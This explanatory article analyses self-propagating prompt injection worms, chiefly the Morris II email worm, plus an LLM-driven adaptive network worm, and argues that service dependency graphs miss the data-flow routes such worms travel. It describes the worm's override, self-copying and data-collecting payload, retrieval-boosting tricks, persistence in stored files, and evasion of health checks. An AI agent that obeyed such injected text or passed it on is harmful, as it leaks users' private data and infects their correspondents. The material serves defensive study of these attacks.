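# Self-propagating prompt injection worms and the limits of dependency-based blast-radius estimates

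## Prompt injection, worms and blast radius

A prompt injection worm is text that takes over a language-model agent and makes it pass the text on to other agents. An agent here is a language model connected to tools, stores or messages, so that its output can change something outside the conversation, for example by sending an email, editing a file or writing to a shared memory. The worm works because language models receive instructions and data in the same form, and it spreads because agents read what other agents have written. Engineers who want to know how far a fault can reach usually consult a map of which services depend on which others. Whether that map also shows the routes a worm can take depends on what its arrows represent.

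### Instructions and data in one input

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The developer of a recruitment tool might write an instruction to score a CV, append the candidate's CV and send both to the model as one prompt. Nothing in that prompt forces the model to treat the instruction as a command and the CV as material to score.

David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Developers can permanently prevent SQL injection by using parameterised queries, because the database engine then never interprets the value as a command. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path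 Insecurity* (2024) describes a similar fix to the telephone network. Whistling into a phone stopped affecting the switches once Signaling System 7, a standard from the 1980s, moved control commands to a separate channel from the voices.

A language model has no such second channel. Developers can train it to prioritize their own instructions, mark untrusted passages or scan incoming text for attacks, and all of these make a takeover less likely. But, as David C explains, each tries to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one, and he thinks it quite possible that no complete fix will ever exist. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can persuade to use its privileges. In earlier advice, the NCSC recommended that developers design a system and its data flows so that they can accept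 the worst case.

Prompt injection is indirect when the attacker plants the instruction in content that a model will later read for someone else, rather than entering it in the conversation. For example, a job candidate might hide a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) gave an early, systematic account of these attacks, demonstrated them against Microsoft's Bing chat and code-completion tools, and listed worms among the possible consequences.

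It is hard to say how often such attacks succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models of the 2025 generation in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and a fake marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable. Claude Opus 4.5 gave way least often, in 0.5% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often, in 8.5%.

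Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on what an attacker could do in a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But two features of the count lower the rates. In most scenarios, an attack had to stay hidden in the agent's final message as well as do its harm. The attempts also include every draft that a participant tried and dropped, whereas about 13% of the 67,634 attacks submitted for judging succeeded. An attacker who has found a text that works can reuse it, so the rate per draft is a poor guide to how well a finished text would work against the next agent. The competition measured single takeovers and did not measure spread.

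### How a planted text reaches the model

Many agents read far more than their users show them. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a store of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. For example, if a user asks an email assistant when a supplier will deliver, the software might search the user's mailbox and add emails about the delivery to the model's input.

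1. **Index.** Before any question arrives, the software stores each message in the mailbox, typically together with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that messages on similar subjects lie close together.
2. **Search.** When the user asks about the delivery, the software looks up the few stored messages that lie closest to the question.
3. **Add to the input.** The software places the text of those messages next to the question, and the model writes its answer from all of it.

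Anyone who knows the user's address can therefore put text into the store, even if the user never opens the message. The message does nothing until a search retrieves it, which may happen weeks later in answer to a harmless question. The attacker's text is then in the same input as the user's. *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes how Morris II, a worm that researchers built to attack assistants of this type, spread to other users' stores through the assistant's own replies.

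### Worms made of text and worms made of code

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Unlike a virus, it does not attach itself to another program. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released an early worm from MIT's network on 2 November 1988. It spread among VAX and Sun-3 computers running Berkeley Unix. It was the first worm to draw wide press attention, and it led to the first felony conviction under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986.

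A prompt injection worm is text that instructs an AI agent to copy it. It usually also contains a payload, which is a harmful instruction such as one to collect personal data. The email, document, memory file or message in which the text travels or is stored is its carrier, and each passage from an infected agent to a new one is a hop. By the strict definition the text is closer to a virus, because it needs a host to read it and has no effect in a mailbox with no agent attached. Researchers still call it a worm because each agent it takes over becomes a source of infection for the next.

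The phrase "AI worm" also covers malware that uses a language model to carry out attacks. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues), a June 2026 preprint led from the University of Toronto, describes one that the team built and released inside a sealed test network. Older worms such as WannaCry, which struck in 2017, carried a fixed set of exploits (ways to use particular software flaws), so patching those flaws stopped them. The Toronto worm instead uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, to examine each machine it reaches, pick a likely weakness and write an attack for it. Once it gains control, it installs a copy of itself and looks for further targets. The model can run on a single graphics processor, and copies of the worm on weaker devices send their queries to infected machines that have one, so the worm does not depend on any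 company's AI service.

Guan and colleagues ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on 33 virtual machines that included Linux servers, Windows systems and small connected devices. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. The most widely repeated figure, that it exploited 73.8% of the network, does not quite match these averages, since 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 identified vulnerabilities gives 73.8%, so the published percentage probably leaves out machines where the worm never found the vulnerability.

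Only 44% of exploitation attempts succeeded, and about two-thirds of the failures came from malformed attack code, but other copies of the worm kept returning to the difficult machines until an attempt worked. Using public advisories, the worm also gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three additional machines with vulnerabilities disclosed in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended.

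The test network was easy to attack because Guan and colleagues had planted at least one vulnerability on every machine and ran no active defences. They say the experiment does not test whether the worm could find rare weak spots in a well-kept network or escape monitoring. A shared pool of processors served the model in the main runs, but in a separate test the worm set up its own model service and launched a new copy in 68.8% of 32 attempts. Trevor Horwitz, the security chief of the firm TrustNet, said in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* (2026) that real company networks are messy, and that their old systems and security tools make it harder for a worm to spread than in a laboratory.

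The important difference between the two kinds of worm, for estimating reach, is the route they take. The Toronto worm travels along network connections to machines with a weakness. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that segmenting the network, revoking credentials, isolating infected hosts and patching all still break its paths. A text worm comes in through a channel that the recipient keeps open on purpose, and the agent that reads it acts with permissions it already holds. It needs no flaw in the machine or stolen password, so a company could patch every server it owns without closing that route. Guan and colleagues make much the same distinction, saying that the model drives the attack in their worm, while in earlier prompt worms it is mainly the target or the environment through which the text moves.

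### Blast radius and the service dependency graph

The blast radius of a failure or compromise is the set of systems, data and people that it can harm. Begg and Kang (2025), in *Transforming monoliths with cell-based architecture*, a talk for Amazon's cloud division AWS, define it as the largest impact that a failure or faulty change might have. Google's book on secure and reliable systems compares limiting the radius to building a ship in compartments, so that one leak does not sink it. The book applies this idea to intruders as well as accidents. It advises giving different jobs different roles, because someone who takes over one job on Google's network can impersonate that job's role and reach all the data open to other jobs with the same role.

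Engineers can also shrink the blast radius by splitting a service into isolated copies, called cells, and assigning each customer to one using a key such as the customer's ID. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* describes this approach. With five equal cells, the failure of one affects about a fifth of the customers.

To estimate a blast radius before anything breaks, engineers need to know which services rely on which others. A service dependency graph shows this with arrows, each pointing from a service to one it needs in order to work. Nobody can draw such a graph by hand for a product like Google Maps, which has thousands of components. Klein and Klein (2024), in *Hunting for Risky Dependencies*, explain how Google builds it from traffic. Each request carries a tag naming the service that started the chain of calls, and the logs record which service made each call and which received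 it. Each such pair becomes an arrow. Engineers can then keep only the chains that began with a member of the public to see which services the public's requests rely on.

The method can reveal dependencies that a system's owners did not know about. Klein and Klein report that in early 2022 engineers discovered that a page in Google Pay showing past purchases fetched shop details from an internal Google Maps database, which its owners had not designed for that use. About 30 services in Google's search, advertising and commerce products turned out to depend on internal parts of Maps. The method can still miss dependencies, because the tag can get lost when one service queues work for another instead of calling it directly.

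To read the graph, an engineer finds the failed service and follows the arrows backwards: to every service that needs it, then to every service that needs one of those, until no new names turn up. For a failed service *s*, the estimate is

*R(s)* = {*s*} ∪ {every service *v* from which a path of arrows leads to *s*}.

This is the full reach only if every arrow on the path is a critical dependency. In that case, a failure five steps down can stop a service as surely as a failure in something the service calls directly. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) defines a critical dependency as one whose malfunction causes a corresponding malfunction in the service that needs it. If a service can do without something it calls, the engineer removes that arrow and the estimate shrinks.

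Amazon's outage of October 2025 illustrates the procedure. Late on 19 October, a fault in an automated system left DynamoDB, a database service, with an empty address record in Amazon's Northern Virginia region, so other systems could not find it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the dependencies on DynamoDB. The software that manages the physical servers behind EC2, Amazon's rented virtual machines, needs DynamoDB for its routine checks, so customers could not launch new machines. Redshift, a data-analysis service, repairs its clusters by launching EC2 machines, so some clusters stayed unavailable long after DynamoDB had recovered. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy because they could continue without the failed checks. The outage also disabled the messenger Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

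One effect spread beyond the region that should have contained it. For about an hour and a half, Redshift customers in every region were unable to run queries with one type of login, because a defect made the software call a service in Northern Virginia. An engineer whose dependency graph lacked that link would have underestimated the blast radius, even though the method of reading the graph was sound.

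In a data-flow graph, by contrast, an arrow from one place to another means that content written at the first can be read at the second. In Klein and Klein's example, a shop owner changes a web address in her Google listing, and the change passes through moderation and storage to a stranger looking at the map.

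## Experiments with email assistants that search past mail

Email is a data flow of this kind, because what one person writes appears in another's mailbox. If an assistant drafts replies from past mail, text can pass from one mailbox to the next without anyone choosing to forward it. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) used this to build Morris II, which they call the first worm designed for networks of generative AI applications. They named it after the 1988 Morris worm because Cornell students developed both. The paper appeared in March 2024, and a January 2025 revision kept the idea but replaced the experiments with larger ones.

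### What the worm requires

In the revision, Cohen and colleagues list four conditions that put an application at risk:

- It accepts input from users.
- It keeps adding new material, such as incoming mail, to the store that it searches.
- It exchanges messages with copies of the same application on other people's machines.
- It writes those messages with the help of what it finds in the store.

A chatbot that answers questions from a fixed set of manuals is not at risk, for example, because nothing an outsider sends enters its store. Cohen and colleagues believe the email assistants in Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini for Workspace meet all four conditions. The attacker only needs to be able to email one user, and needs no knowledge of the model, the search software or the mail already in the store.

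The worm's text has three parts. The first is an override that gets the model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. The second is an instruction that makes the model copy the worm's text into its answer. The third is the payload, which in the main tests was an instruction to collect private details from the other emails in the input. Each part can be worded in many ways, so a filter that looks for one fixed text would miss other versions.

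Cohen and colleagues also state formally what the text has to achieve. Let *G* be the model, *j* the override, *r* the copying instruction and *m* the payload, and let ‖ join two pieces of text. One pass through the model must give

*G*(*pre*₁ ‖ *j* ‖ *r* ‖ *m* ‖ *suf*₁) → *pre*₂ ‖ *j* ‖ *r* ‖ *m* ‖ *p*₂ ‖ *suf*₂

Here *pre* and *suf* are harmless text before and after the worm, and *p* is whatever the payload produced, such as a list of phone numbers. To travel further, the text must also survive when each answer becomes part of the next input. After *n* − 1 passes, the output must still have the form

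*pre*ₙ ‖ *j* ‖ *r* ‖ *m* ‖ *p*ₙ ‖ *suf*ₙ

The three working parts stay the same from one mailbox to the next. Everything around them can change, including the harmless opening, which the assistant rewrites at every hop.

### One infection, from the first email to the third mailbox

Suppose the attacker writes to Maria, who uses an email assistant of this type, and that her customer Tom uses the same assistant.

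1. The attacker sends Maria an email that begins with some harmless text and also contains the worm. Her assistant adds the email to its store, and her mailbox is now infected.
2. Some time later, Tom emails Maria with a question. Her assistant searches the store for past messages that resemble his.
3. If the attacker's email is among the closest matches, the software places it in the model's input together with the other matches and Tom's question.
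4. The model drafts a normal answer to Tom. Because it also follows the worm's instructions, it adds a copy of the worm and some private details from Maria's other emails.
5. The reply goes to Tom.
6. Tom's assistant adds the reply to its own store, so a third mailbox now holds the worm. The next time his assistant retrieves that message for a draft, the worm can move on to someone else.

The worm can also spread from Maria's mailbox when she starts an email herself. The assistant then searches the store using her subject line or the few sentences she has written.

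In the first version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues describe this kind of spread as passive, because one infection does not trigger the next. They also call Morris II a "zero-click" worm. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, this means only that the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. The application must still store, retrieve and process the message.

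### Ordinary correspondence decides who receives it

Tom received the worm because he had written to Maria, and the attacker may never have heard of him. Cohen and colleagues clarify in their threat model that the worm's text affects only what the model writes. The application chooses the recipient as usual, by replying to the sender or using the address the user entered.

The attacker therefore does nothing after sending the first email. Morris II exposes the private details it collects to whoever Maria is writing to, and doesn't send them back to the attacker. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues say the data-collecting version is meant to embarrass its victims, and they suggest spam, propaganda and phishing as other uses. An attacker who wanted Maria's data for extortion would need another way to get it.

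Who writes to whom therefore also determines the possible hops. The people who correspond most with Maria are the most exposed, and a second infected reply to Tom does not infect another mailbox. An attacker can choose the first victim and a subject that makes retrieval more likely, but cannot control the order in which the worm then reaches people or whether it reaches a particular person.

### The Enron experiments

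Cohen and colleagues tested their worm on an email client they wrote themselves, rather than a commercial product, to avoid releasing it. They built the client with LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, and connected it to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. The emails came from a public collection from Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. They chose 20 employees at random and gave each one a store of 100 real emails, 50 received and 50 sent. They then added the worm to each store, bringing the total to 101 emails.

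The client drafted mail in three ways: it wrote a new email from a subject line, expanded text an employee had written, or replied to an email the employee had received. Each method used 50 of each employee's emails, one per trial. With 20 employees, this made 1,000 trials per method and 3,000 in all. The software excluded the email under test from the search.

For each method, Cohen and colleagues measured how often the search retrieved the worm, how often the model copied it and how often the model carried out the payload, then multiplied the three rates to get a combined success rate. When the client placed 20 emails in the model's input, the combined rate was about 20% for replies and for expanded drafts. It was lower for new emails written from a subject line. The worm in these trials opened with a paragraph about Enron, and the subject lines didn't contain the company's name, so the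 search found the worm less often. Cohen and colleagues conclude from the 20% figure that the worm would reach a new client about once in every five emails that a user sends or receives.

The scoring makes this figure too low in some ways and too high in another. A copy counted only if the model reproduced all three working parts word for word, although a slightly altered copy might work as well. (The team's detector, the Virtual Donkey, looks for this kind of overlap between input and output.) The payload counted as a success if even one private item from the input appeared in the answer. Multiplying the rates also assumes that copying and payload success are independent, but both depend on whether the model follows the worm's instructions at all. For example, if a model did both in 80% of drafts and neither in the rest, the true joint rate would be 80%, but multiplication would give 64%.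 The worm can also spread when its payload fails, since a reply that contains the worm but no private details still infects Tom's store.

### How often the search finds the worm

Retrieval depends on the harmless text at the start of the email and on the embedding model, which turns each message into a list of numbers for the search to compare. Cohen and colleagues tried five 63-word openings with one of Google's embedding models, including an encyclopedia paragraph about Enron and a note of congratulation. They then kept the encyclopedia paragraph and compared five embedding models. In these tests, they varied the share of stored messages that the search returned.

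| Opening text | Embedding model | Share of the store that the search returned | How often this included the worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia paragraph on Enron | Google | 70% | 77.1% |
| Note of congratulation | Google | 70% | 19.5% |
| Encyclopedia paragraph on Enron | Google | 60% | 57.1% |
| Encyclopedia paragraph on Enron | GTE, medium | 60% | 34.7% |
| Encyclopedia paragraph on Enron | GTE, large | 60% | 34.0% |
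| Encyclopedia paragraph on Enron | GTE, small | 60% | 19.9% |

The best result, 77.1% for the encyclopedia paragraph, is only slightly better than chance. When a search returns 70% of a store, a message picked at random will be among the results 70% of the time. Every other result in the table is worse than that. In the main experiment, the search returned 20 of the 100 emails available, and the combined success rate was also about 20%. If the model nearly always obeyed the worm once it was in the input, as a separate test suggests, then retrieval in that experiment was probably close to chance too.

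The infection rate therefore depends heavily on the size of the mailbox. If the assistant retrieves 20 messages from a mailbox of 10,000 for each draft, a message picked at random would be included only 0.2% of the time. An infected email on a subject the user often writes about would be retrieved more often, and it stays in the mailbox, where later searches can find it. But the rate of one infection per five emails comes from very small mailboxes, and the experiment gives no evidence that it would hold in large ones.

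In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether malicious text would be retrieved in the first place. They criticise earlier work for guaranteeing that the text reached the model, for example by having the user ask about the latest email. When they planted ordinary malicious text in 11 standard document collections, natural questions never retrieved it. They then added a short opening tailored to the question they expected a user to ask, which brought the text into the top results almost every time across eight embedding models. This cost as little as $0.21 per question with OpenAI's models. In one test, a user asked for a summary of emails on a common subject, and a single planted email led GPT-4o to send out the user's private login keys in over 80% of trials.

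So retrieval is a serious obstacle for a careless attacker but a small one for an attacker who can predict the question. Prediction is harder for a worm, which has to be retrieved again in each new mailbox, where people ask about other things. The opening of the email also changes at each hop. The encyclopedia paragraph helped Morris II in the first mailbox, but the copy that reaches Tom begins with the assistant's reply to his question. This change might make retrieval less likely, or it might make it more likely because the reply concerns a subject Tom raised. Cohen and colleagues did not measure the effect.

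### How long the text survives copying

To test whether the worm weakens as it spreads, Cohen and colleagues arranged the 20 employees in 50 random orders and sent it down each chain. At each hop, they gave the model the last infected email along with 9 to 99 of the next employee's own emails. The model then wrote a new email on the same subject as one the employee had actually sent, and its output went to the next employee. The 50 chains of 20 hops produced 1,000 drafts.

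The model both copied the worm and carried out the payload more than 90% of the time through the 11th hop. The rate then fell to between 40% and 80% by the 20th hop, depending on how many emails were in the input. Cohen and colleagues attribute the decline to randomness in the model's output, but randomness alone would probably stop a similar share of chains at every hop. If the rates are read as the share of chains in which the worm still worked, the loss was at most about 1% per hop through the 11th and between 1% and 9% per hop after that. The message may therefore also have become less effective as it spread, for instance because leftovers from earlier hops built up in it.

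Cohen and colleagues put the worm in the chains' input themselves, so they assume that the search finds it every time. The chains show that the text can survive many rounds of copying, but not how fast it would spread across 11 real mailboxes, where the search might never retrieve it for most drafts.

In a further test, Cohen and colleagues ran the chains on four models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini) with 10 emails in the input. Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the worm and carried out the payload close to 100% of the time throughout the chain. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell to 64% by the 20th hop. The worm kept spreading because the models could copy text accurately, which is normally a useful skill in an assistant.

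Results in the first version of the paper hint that better models can make the problem worse. Cohen and colleagues used 50 emails from one author's account and tested GPT-4 and the older Gemini Pro. With 5 to 15 emails in the input, Gemini Pro always followed the worm's instructions, but the search included the worm only 5% to 10% of the time. With 35 to 50 emails, the search included the worm 65% to 100% of the time, but Gemini Pro followed its instructions in at most 30% of cases. With longer inputs, success also depended on the worm's position in the input. The worm spread best at 20 to 30 emails, where Cohen and colleagues expected a new infection for every two to five emails received.

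This trade-off had largely disappeared by the revision. Gemini 1.5 Flash still followed the worm's instructions more than 90% of the time with 100 emails in the input, at least for the first 11 hops. The comparison is loose because the two versions used different emails and wording. But a model that handles long inputs well removes one of the limits on the worm, because the software can retrieve more emails without the model missing the attacker's instructions.

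### What the payload collects

The success rates are a poor measure of how much private data would leak, because one correct item was enough to count as a success. Cohen and colleagues therefore generated another 1,000 drafts with a payload written to extract only email addresses. They scored the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only when the model finds most of the real addresses and invents few. The score fell from 0.78 with 10 emails in the input to 0.58 with 100, while the share of returned addresses that were not in the input rose from 26% to 37%. A common mistake was to build a plausible Enron address from a name in an old email thread.

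A leak from this worm would thus mix real details with false ones, and the recipient would have no easy way to tell them apart. That would make the leak less valuable to a thief, but perhaps no less embarrassing for the victim. In a separate paper, *Unleashing Worms and Extracting Data*, the same team (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) reports that an attacker who can override a model can move from extracting names and numbers to extracting whole documents from the store.

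### The image variant

The first version of the paper also describes a worm that needs no searchable store. It targets an assistant that decides whether to treat each incoming email as spam, reply to it or forward it. Cohen and colleagues built such an assistant on LLaVA, an open model that reads both images and text. The assistant classified a genuine advertisement from the drone maker DJI as spam. After they altered the attached picture so slightly that a person would hardly see the difference, the assistant classified the same email as one to forward.

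Here the assistant forwards the message as soon as it has processed it, so each infection leads directly to the next. But the attacker needs far more knowledge, because preparing the picture requires access to the inner workings of the assistant's model, or of another model similar enough for the picture to work on both. The demonstration was also small, as the assistant had only eight recent emails to consult.

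In this variant, the model helps choose who receives the message. After deciding to forward the email, the assistant prompts the model to pick people from the recent mail who might be interested in it, then sends it to them. The attacker still does not name anyone. The next victim is someone the user already exchanges email with, whether the application replies to the last sender or the model picks from past correspondents. The revision dropped this experiment and left worms that spread through images and other media to future work.

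### Assistants in real use

None of the tests had a person read the draft before it was sent, which may be the largest gap between the experiments and everyday use. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) describes two modes for email assistants. In one, the assistant writes a draft and the user edits, discards or approves it. In the other, the user gives a general instruction, and the assistant writes and sends the email by itself.

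A draft infected with Morris II would look very odd, because the normal reply would be followed by the worm's full instructions and a list of up to 20 private details. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that all of this is visible, and write that attackers might be able to hide the instructions but that anyone who checked would still see the private details. Some of their other payloads, such as one that adds a few sentences of advertising, would be less noticeable. Most people who read the draft would probably still delete it, so the measured rates apply mainly to assistants that send mail unsupervised and to users who approve drafts without reading them.

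User review is only a partial defence. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* notes that a hostile sender can extract sensitive information from the inbox even if the user has final approval.

The other large gap is the software. The simple client placed retrieved emails directly in the model's input, and the revision reports no test on a commercial assistant, which may have filters that the client lacked. *Compositional Threat Analysis* therefore treats Morris II as evidence that such a worm is feasible, not as an outbreak on public email systems. Starlog's *RAGworm*, an unsigned article about the team's published code, lists a full demonstration on Gemini Workspace among the materials. The article is weak evidence because it only describes the materials second-hand, and it gives no success rate for the demonstration.

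The evidence that commercial assistants are open to attack is firmer, though it does not cover this worm. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, 2025) assessed prompt-based attacks on assistants in production and rated 73% of the threats it analysed as a high or critical risk to users. Google deployed countermeasures after the researchers reported their findings, and the paper estimates that such measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. These ratings do not measure how often one infected mailbox would infect another.

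*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the Morris II work, renames the worm RAGworm and makes the strongest claim about its speed. It reports that each infected client compromises 20 new ones within one to three days. If so, the worm's reproduction number, the average number of new agents that one infected agent infects before someone cleans it, would be at least 20 wherever cleaning takes more than three days.

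At the January 2025 rate of one infection per five emails, 20 infections would take about 100 emails within three days. At least 20 different people would have to receive an infected copy, and all of them would need an assistant that meets the four conditions. This is possible for a busy salesperson at a company where everyone has the same software, but it is a lot for most other people. A higher infection rate per email would make 20 infections easier to reach, while a larger mailbox or a habit of reading drafts would make it harder.

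No published study appears to have repeated the mailbox-to-mailbox experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence is the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, in which fewer than one in ten attempts succeeded against even the most vulnerable model. That rate is not comparable with the 90% or more that Morris II achieved once it was in the input, because the competition's count includes abandoned drafts, while Cohen and colleagues tested one text that they already knew worked. A fair comparison would add a copying instruction to the few competition texts that succeeded and count how many hops each one makes on a current model.

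## Why the worm's path is missing from a service dependency graph

Maria's assistant passed the Morris II worm to Tom because he had written to her. An arrow in a service dependency graph means that one service needs another in order to work. Neither assistant needs the other, so the graph has no arrow between them. An engineer who used it to estimate the blast radius of Maria's assistant would leave Tom out, even if the graph was complete and up to date.

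### What each graph predicts

If a service *s* fails, a dependency graph predicts harm to every service in *R(s)*, which contains *s* and all services that depend on it directly or indirectly.

A data-flow graph can include the same services together with the mailboxes, documents and memory files they use. Its arrows run from where content is written to where it can be read, so if a worm starts at *s*, the predicted harm is

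*W(s)* = {*s*} ∪ {every place *v* to which a path of arrows leads from *s*}.

An engineer therefore follows the arrows backwards to find *R(s)* and forwards to find *W(s)*.

The second idea predates language models. Fred Cohen (1987), who is not the Cohen of the Morris II team, showed that a computer virus could infect the "transitive closure of shared information", meaning everything the information can reach in any number of steps. He was writing about infected programs, but his reasoning depends only on who can receive what from whom, so it also applies to text that agents follow as instructions.

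An arrow into a language-model agent should stand only for a read that places a file's contents where they can influence decisions, such as in a model's input. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, call this an exposed read. They distinguish it from an opaque read, in which an ordinary program opens the file and passes on only a limited result, such as an error code. For example, a program that checks a document's format and reports that it is valid does not expose the model to the text inside.

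Zha and Wang treat every exposed read of untrusted text as a possible takeover, because nobody can decide in general whether the text changed what the model did next. *W(s)* is similarly cautious and includes every place the worm could reach, however unlikely.

A dependency graph can predict the effects of outages well. Krasnovsky and Zorkin (2025), in *Model Discovery and Graph Simulation*, extracted one automatically from the traffic of a benchmark social network, simulated random failures on it, and ran matching failure experiments on the real services. With no spare copies of the services, the graph predicted a resilience score of 0.161, and 16 trials gave 0.186. With spare copies, both values were 0.305. This was a single benchmark application, but the close match suggests that the problem is using a dependency graph to predict how a worm spreads, and that a more accurate graph of the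 same kind would not help.

### Outages go to callers and text goes to readers

An outage spreads from a service to its callers. Text moves in the same direction when a caller reads from the service, but in the opposite direction when the caller writes to it.

| Relation between *u* and *v* | Direction in which an outage can spread | Direction in which text can spread |
|---|---|---|
| *u* calls *v* to read something | from *v* to *u* | from *v* to *u* |
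| *u* calls *v* to write something | from *v* to *u* | from *u* to *v* |
| *v* later reads a file that *u* left somewhere | neither | from *u* to *v* |

Google Pay's use of the Maps database, described earlier, belongs in the first row. Pay cannot show shop details if the database fails, and it can receive an instruction that a shop owner plants in a listing. The dependency graph gives the right direction for both events. If every arrow in a system were a read of this kind and the system had no other data flows, *R(s)* and *W(s)* would be the same set.

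Sending mail belongs in the second row. The sender's software calls the recipient's mail server, so an outage there delays the sender, while the text travels in the opposite direction, from sender to recipient.

In the third row, the two services never call each other, so a dependency graph may have no arrow between them. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019), a paper about failure tests at Netflix, defines a dependency as either a configured client for remote calls or a command in Hystrix, Netflix's library for handling calls that fail. By that definition, an assistant that reads a document another assistant saved last month does not depend on the other assistant. The definition suits Netflix's purpose, which is to plan experiments that make calls fail deliberately.

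Ignoring the direction of dependencies and linking any two services that share a neighbour would make the estimate too large to be useful. This would connect Maria's and Tom's assistants if both call the same mail server, but it would also connect Maria's assistant to those of thousands of people she has never written to.

### Stored text can act weeks later

An outage does harm while it lasts and during the repairs that follow. When DynamoDB recovered in October 2025, the services that depended on it could start to recover too. But a worm's text can remain in a mailbox or file when no infected agent is running, and can infect an agent that reads it later.

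Zha and Wang describe the pattern as a sequence of three events involving a file *f*:

*write*(*f*, *t*₁) → *exposed read*(*f*, *t*₂) → *harmful action*(*t*₃), with *t*₁ < *t*₂ < *t*₃.

An agent writes attacker-influenced text to the file *f*. Later, an agent reads *f* into its input and uses its ordinary permissions to do something harmful, such as sending the text onwards. The formula does not limit the time between these events. A list of which agents may read or write *f* also cannot show whether a harmful write has already happened.

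*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates groups of people who each have a personal assistant with a private memory. The assistants cannot message each other. Text passes between them only when one person's assistant writes a file that another person's assistant later reads, and the gap between the two can be long. In runs with 30 people, an infected file typically infected a reader within about three time steps, but one file was still infecting new readers 41 steps after an assistant wrote it. In another run, one line of infections stopped for 23 steps and then reached five more assistants.

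An assistant that resists injected text still leaves it where other assistants can read it. In one run, the first assistant to read a planted file ignored the attacker's instructions, but three assistants that read the same file later adopted them. In an outage, by contrast, a service that can run without the failed one also protects its own dependents.

Restarting the agent may not stop the worm. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes agents that write self-propagating ideas into files, where the ideas survive a reset of the agents' working context. *Share-Borne AI Virus* warns that clearing an assistant's memory does not end an outbreak, because the next infected file can reinfect the assistant.

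Timing can also make the reachable set smaller. If B sent a document to C on Monday and received the worm on Tuesday, that document cannot have carried the worm to C. A graph of all the mail a company sent in a year will contain many such paths, where the second hop happened before the first. *The spreading of computer viruses on time-varying networks* (2019) finds that ignoring how contacts change over time can misrepresent a virus's ability to spread, although its network model leaves out features of real social networks such as communities. To exclude impossible paths, an engineer needs to date the arrows and follow them only in chronological order.

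### Mail and shared files cross company borders

A company can record calls between its own services, and it may know which outside services it uses. But an email to a supplier creates no dependency on the supplier's assistant. The company may not even know the supplier has one.

The two assistants also don't need to run the same software. In a closed test environment, Zha and Wang passed a worm over three hops between agents built on different frameworks, without adapting the text to each one. The agents only had to share a messaging channel. Zha and Wang withhold the frameworks' names and most of the numbers while the frameworks' developers work on fixes, so the paper supports the claim that a worm can spread between frameworks but provides little evidence of how often it would succeed.

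Even inside one organisation, engineers may not know all the routes a worm could take. *Causality and Decision-making* (2025) points out that calls between small, loosely connected services are hard to reconstruct because their dependencies change while the system runs. Data flows can be just as hard to list. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined 14 deployments of agent-testing software for ways that supposedly separate test runs could communicate.

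Wu and colleagues found a route between containers in mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent that runs each task in its own Docker container (an isolated environment for running software). By default, the containers joined the same network. The researchers started a small service in one container and read three newly generated markers from it in another, although the containers shared no files. When they disconnected the receiving container from the network, the transfer failed. They gave the receiving container the service's address and used no language model, so the test shows that a route existed but not that an agent would find it. A data-flow graph drawn from the intended design would have left this route out.

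### An infected assistant still answers normally

Engineers use health checks to see whether a service is responding, and circuit breakers to stop sending it requests after too many calls fail. *Causality and Decision-making* lists circuit breakers, traffic redirection and staged rollouts among the standard quick remedies.

These remedies might not affect a worm. Cohen and colleagues' Morris II prompt instructs the assistant to answer the email normally before doing anything else. The assistant replies on time and returns no error, so a health check would pass and a circuit breaker would not trip. If an engineer redirected Maria's traffic to a standby assistant, the standby would search the same mailbox and could retrieve the same email.

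More refined measures of dependency have the same limitation. *AID* (2021) argues that treating dependency as yes-or-no is too crude for diagnosing failures in large cloud systems, and proposes measuring how strongly one service depends on another by comparing their recorded statuses. That should help engineers find the cause of an outage, but an infected assistant's status can stay normal throughout the infection.

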